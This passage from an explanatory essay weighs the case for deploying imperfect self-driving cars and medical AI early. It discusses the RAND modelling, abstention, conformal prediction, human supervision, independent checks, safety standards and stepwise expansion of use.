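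In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths over 50 years, or about 10,000 a year. Selling early saved more lives than waiting in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

The imperfect early cars would themselves save hardly any of those lives. The number saved in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of miles that automated cars drive, times the reduction in risk. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 185 lives a year if they drove 5 percent of the miles. Cars that are 90 percent safer would save about 26,600 if they drove 80 percent.

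The advantage of selling the cars early therefore comes mainly from the assumption that doing so makes them improve and spread sooner. Kalra and Groves had reason to assume this, since more cars on the road collect more data. But they state that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or how quickly people will adopt them, and running more scenarios doesn't provide evidence of either.

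In practice, Waymo took a middle course between the two policies, starting in a small area and expanding gradually. Its record shows that a developer can make a car much safer than the average driver without first selling millions of mediocre ones, although a larger fleet might have improved faster.

The same arithmetic supports a stronger defence of early use. If the early cars turned out to be 10 percent more dangerous than people and drove 5 percent of miles, they would cause 185 extra deaths a year. That would be a serious loss but a small one compared with the later gains, provided somebody notices the problem and stops it.

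By the method RAND used for its 2016 mileage estimates, self-driving cars would need to drive about 22 billion miles to have even a 50 percent chance of showing that they cause 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. A test fleet would take centuries to drive that far, while cars driving 5 percent of American miles would take less than two months. The best evidence that early use is safe therefore comes only after it has begun.

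When the report appeared, Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

### What the total leaves out

The average number of deaths can hide a risk that all the cars share. Suppose automated cars drive most American miles, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update or a hacker makes them kill 100,000 people. On average this adds only 100 deaths a year, far fewer than the cars prevent. But human drivers can't all fail at once, and a country might reasonably give up a lot to avoid a disaster of that size.

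Deaths can rise in some groups even when the total falls. If deaths inside cars fall from 800 to 500 while pedestrian deaths rise from 200 to 300, the total falls by 20 percent. Unlike the passengers, who chose to ride in the cars, the pedestrians didn't choose to walk near them.

Switching to a self-driving car can raise even the passenger's own risk. A sober, careful driver might have half the average risk of a fatal crash. In a car that is only 10 percent safer than the average driver, that person's risk rises by 80 percent. A drunk driver would still be safer switching, so early self-driving cars could do a lot of good if the most dangerous drivers used them, but those drivers aren't necessarily the people who buy new cars.

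Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* notes that the early cars would still cause many crashes, injuries and deaths. Kalra herself warned that a loss of trust after one of these crashes could lead to a backlash that halts the whole industry, which would result in the most deaths of all. Cruise shut down after its crash in San Francisco, which gives her warning some support, though Waymo carried on. She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between selling cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

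### Where there is no expert

The decision changes when there is no human expert to use instead of the system. In a hypothetical district without a dermatologist, 1,000 people have a worrying mole, and 20 of them have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Without the program, five of the 20 would travel to a city hospital. One version of the mole program catches 80 percent of melanomas, fewer than a dermatologist would, and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless moles. It would send 16 people with melanoma to the city, along with 196 who don't have it. If they all go, the hospital treats 16 cancers instead of 5.

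The benefit depends on who can afford the journey to the hospital. Suppose only the five who would have gone anyway can afford it. On average, the program wrongly reassures one of them, so the hospital treats four cancers instead of five.

The district also has no specialist who can supply the right answers for a test, so the program could do much worse on these patients than on those it learned from without anyone finding out. Nor can anyone nearby take over the cases that are difficult for the program. The shortage of specialists strengthens the case for using an imperfect system, but it also makes the system's failures harder to notice. Sending a random sample of the photographs to specialists elsewhere would help detect those failures, and would cost far less than sending every patient.

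Driving seldom presents this choice, because the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a person with a licence.

### Using it only where it works

Waymo limits the areas where its cars drive, which is a standard safeguard. In Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates until it is safe enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

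A restricted system also needs a way to detect that conditions have changed. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car approved only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can show which road the car is on, but recognising fog may require a camera and another learned program that makes its own mistakes. If there is fog on 1 percent of trips and the detector misses it 5 percent of the time, one trip in 2,000 goes ahead in fog. Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but then it will cancel more trips in clear weather. Limits that a simple sensor can check, such as a map boundary or a top speed, are more dependable than limits that require a program to interpret camera images.

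### Handing over the hard cases

A system can also abstain, passing a case to somebody else instead of answering. Bar-Hillel wanted translation programs to do much the same by printing several possible words instead of one guess that reads smoothly.

Suppose a program judges 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. If it instead refers the hardest 200 to a doctor, and those 200 include 40 of the 50 errors, it makes 10 errors on the other 800, an error rate of 1.25 percent.

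Suppose a program makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, 40 of them on 200 hard cases. Handing those cases to a doctor reduces the total only if the doctor makes fewer errors on them than the program. If the doctor gets 10 percent of them wrong, those 20 errors and the program's remaining 10 make 30, or 3 percent of all patients. If the doctor also makes 40 errors, the total is still 50. The method also fails if the program can't tell which cases are hard. If it hands over 200 patients at random, its error rate on the rest stays at 5 percent.

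Abstaining therefore depends on calibration, which means that among the answers to which a program gives a 99 percent probability, 99 percent are right. The National Academies committee describes a method called conformal prediction that gives a firmer guarantee. For the mole program it would work like this:

1. Engineers take new photographs with known answers and record how much probability the program gave to the right answer each time.
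2. They find the level that the right answer reached in 99 percent of the photographs, say 4 percent.
3. For each new patient, the program lists every answer to which it gives at least 4 percent.
4. If the list contains only one answer, the program gives it. If the list contains both "remove" and "leave", a doctor decides.

The right answer is then on the list for about 99 percent of patients, as long as they resemble the ones in the photographs. But this is an average, so if 1 percent of patients have a rare and deadly kind of mole, the program could leave the right answer off the list for every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

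New kinds of cases are the hardest to catch. The National Academies committee explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If colour and outline were enough to sort the training photographs, the program may not distinguish a new disease that differs only in texture from an ordinary mole, and will classify it with high confidence.

Abstaining also takes time. A patient can usually wait a day for a doctor, but there is no time for a second opinion in a car moving at 60 miles per hour. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests that it should slow down and move closer so that its cameras get a better view. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to give each X-ray either to the AI or to a radiologist also relies on sorting cases well.

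### A person on watch

Many developers keep a person in charge to catch the system's mistakes, but this works poorly when the person has little to do. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. RAND's *The Road to Zero* similarly notes that ordinary driving demands constant alertness from people who predictably become distracted or tired.

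People may also trust the system too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored dials in a simple flight simulator. Those with a usually reliable computer aid missed about 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to report, while those without it missed 3 percent. Experienced radiologists also did far worse when an AI gave them false suggestions.

Improving a system can make the person supervising it less attentive, which can cancel the gain in safety. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its driver misses one mistake in ten, so a mistake goes uncorrected once every 10,000 hours. If engineers improve the car until it makes a mistake only once every 10,000 hours, but the driver stops watching because nothing has gone wrong for years, a mistake still goes uncorrected once every 10,000 hours.

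After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but had not recognised her as a pedestrian.

Training may help, since drivers who understand their car's automation use it better, according to a research summary by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission. Changing the task is probably more effective than asking people to concentrate harder. For example, a doctor can record a diagnosis before seeing the program's, and remote staff can answer requests from a car instead of watching it for hours. But recording a diagnosis first gives up some of the time the program saves, and remote staff can help only if the car sends a request.

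### An independent check

Engineers can add a second, simpler device that doesn't rely on the learned model. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it.

For a car, the check might be a radar that applies the brakes if anything solid is within stopping distance. If the camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the radar misses one in 100, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 100,000. But their failures may not be independent, because a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both. If the radar also misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the network misses, together they miss one in 10,000, which is still a tenth as many as the network alone.

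The check needs a safe action to fall back on. A slow shuttle can stop, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The radar's false alarms therefore matter as much as its misses.

### What engineers can prove

Testing covers only the cases that engineers try, whereas a formal proof covers every input within stated limits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used formal proof to check 45 small neural networks, each with 300 units, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found an input that broke a different rule, a fault that ordinary tests could easily have missed.

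The method doesn't yet work for the networks that recognise pedestrians. Verification researchers work mostly with small images and small networks, and the National Academies committee judged their methods orders of magnitude behind current vision systems. One reason is that the computation a proof needs can grow exponentially with the number of separate cases it has to consider.

Another reason is that somebody has to write a rule for what the network should do. For the aircraft, the rule uses distances and angles. Nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers used learning. Researchers can prove that tiny changes to the pixels won't change a network's answer, but those proofs don't cover snow, which changes the pixels far more. The committee considered it infeasible to extend existing methods to large language models.

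A realistic use of proof is therefore to check a small component that limits a larger one. Engineers might prove that a surgical robot's controller never moves the blade outside a boundary a surgeon has drawn, whatever commands the learned program sends. The proof wouldn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

### What the standards require

Safety engineers begin by deciding how much risk society will accept, which they call tolerable risk. The National Academies committee notes that this varies by use, so a military flight may carry more risk than a commercial one. Engineers then list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. Under the general standard IEC 61508, they assign safety functions a level from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, while an airliner's electronic flight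 controls might need level 4, which requires more backup equipment and stricter tests.

Several standards apply this approach to particular products:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the car meets a situation beyond its abilities. A network that misreads a pedestrian belongs here.
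- UL 4600 requires the maker of an autonomous product to present a safety case, with evidence and reasoning for each claim.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes the problems of using AI in safety functions. A companion document with actual requirements, TS 22440, was still a draft when the committee wrote.

The committee found this guidance useful but insufficient. It wants engineers to divide a system's work into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and to set the required accuracy for each according to the harm an error could do. It also wants a separate team to collect its own test data and an independent body to investigate accidents and near misses.

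These proposals address the main weakness of an average score, but they can't cover a scenario that nobody thought of. The committee acknowledges that engineers can't check before release whether their examples of new situations represent the ones the system will face.

### How mature the technology is

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that developers confuse an impressive demonstration with a finished product. She uses NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system that has succeeded in real missions. A prototype reaches level 6 when it works in a relevant environment, and level 7 when it works in the environment where people will use it. American government auditors consider the risk of developing a product acceptable once the technology reaches level 7.

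Cummings placed driverless cars at level 6, because the successful demonstrations were in favourable places like Arizona and the cars still couldn't work reliably in rain, snow or low sun. She also warned that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. Boeing's 737 had flown for over fifty years, but she put the new control software on the 737 MAX at about level 5 or 6.

This rests on a claim about how networks perceive things. A driver who sees a stop sign half covered by leaves uses experience to fill in the rest, while a network may fail to recognise it because the visible pattern has changed. Cummings thought that learned systems could not reason from context in this way, and that more training examples would fix only one gap at a time. Her example is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped behind a lorry. The lorry driver backed up slowly, expecting the shuttle to do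 the same, and hit it. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and couldn't reverse.

She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. This record doesn't refute her entirely, because remote staff still help the cars and the service avoids many of the conditions she listed. On her scale, the same car could be at level 9 in Phoenix and level 6 in a Denver winter.

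Her remedy is less convincing than her diagnosis. Several of her examples are fatal crashes in which a human supervisor was present but not paying attention, so human oversight had already failed. She does accept that demanding perfection could deny people useful systems, such as slow shuttles in protected areas.

In a 2025 paper, Cummings extended the criticism to generative AI, which includes language models. According to Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, she argues that companies rushed these systems to market without the years of testing that belong in the middle of the scale. She also objects that the systems may give different answers to the same question. That makes them harder to test, but a consistent program can still be unsafe, since it can give the same fatal advice every time.

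### Expanding in steps

The National Academies committee wants makers to show that a system is safe before people use it broadly, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. Kalra and Groves argue, in effect, that some of the evidence can come only from broad use. A gradual release partly addresses both concerns.

The 3/n rule can guide how fast to expand. If the cars have driven n miles without a death, another n miles should cause no more than about three deaths on average. Doubling the total mileage at each step therefore keeps the plausible number of deaths in the next step at about three. If the first 1 million miles are driven with a safety driver on board, eight doublings bring the total to 256 million, close to the 275 million that RAND calculated it would take to show that the cars match human drivers.

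The early steps are still a gamble. Human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths in a million miles, so a record of that length can't show that the cars are as safe as people. Developers have to rely on simulations, and on counts of injuries and near misses, which reveal most problems sooner than deaths do. They should also return to a smaller step when they enter a new city or make a major software update, because the earlier miles are then weaker evidence of safety.
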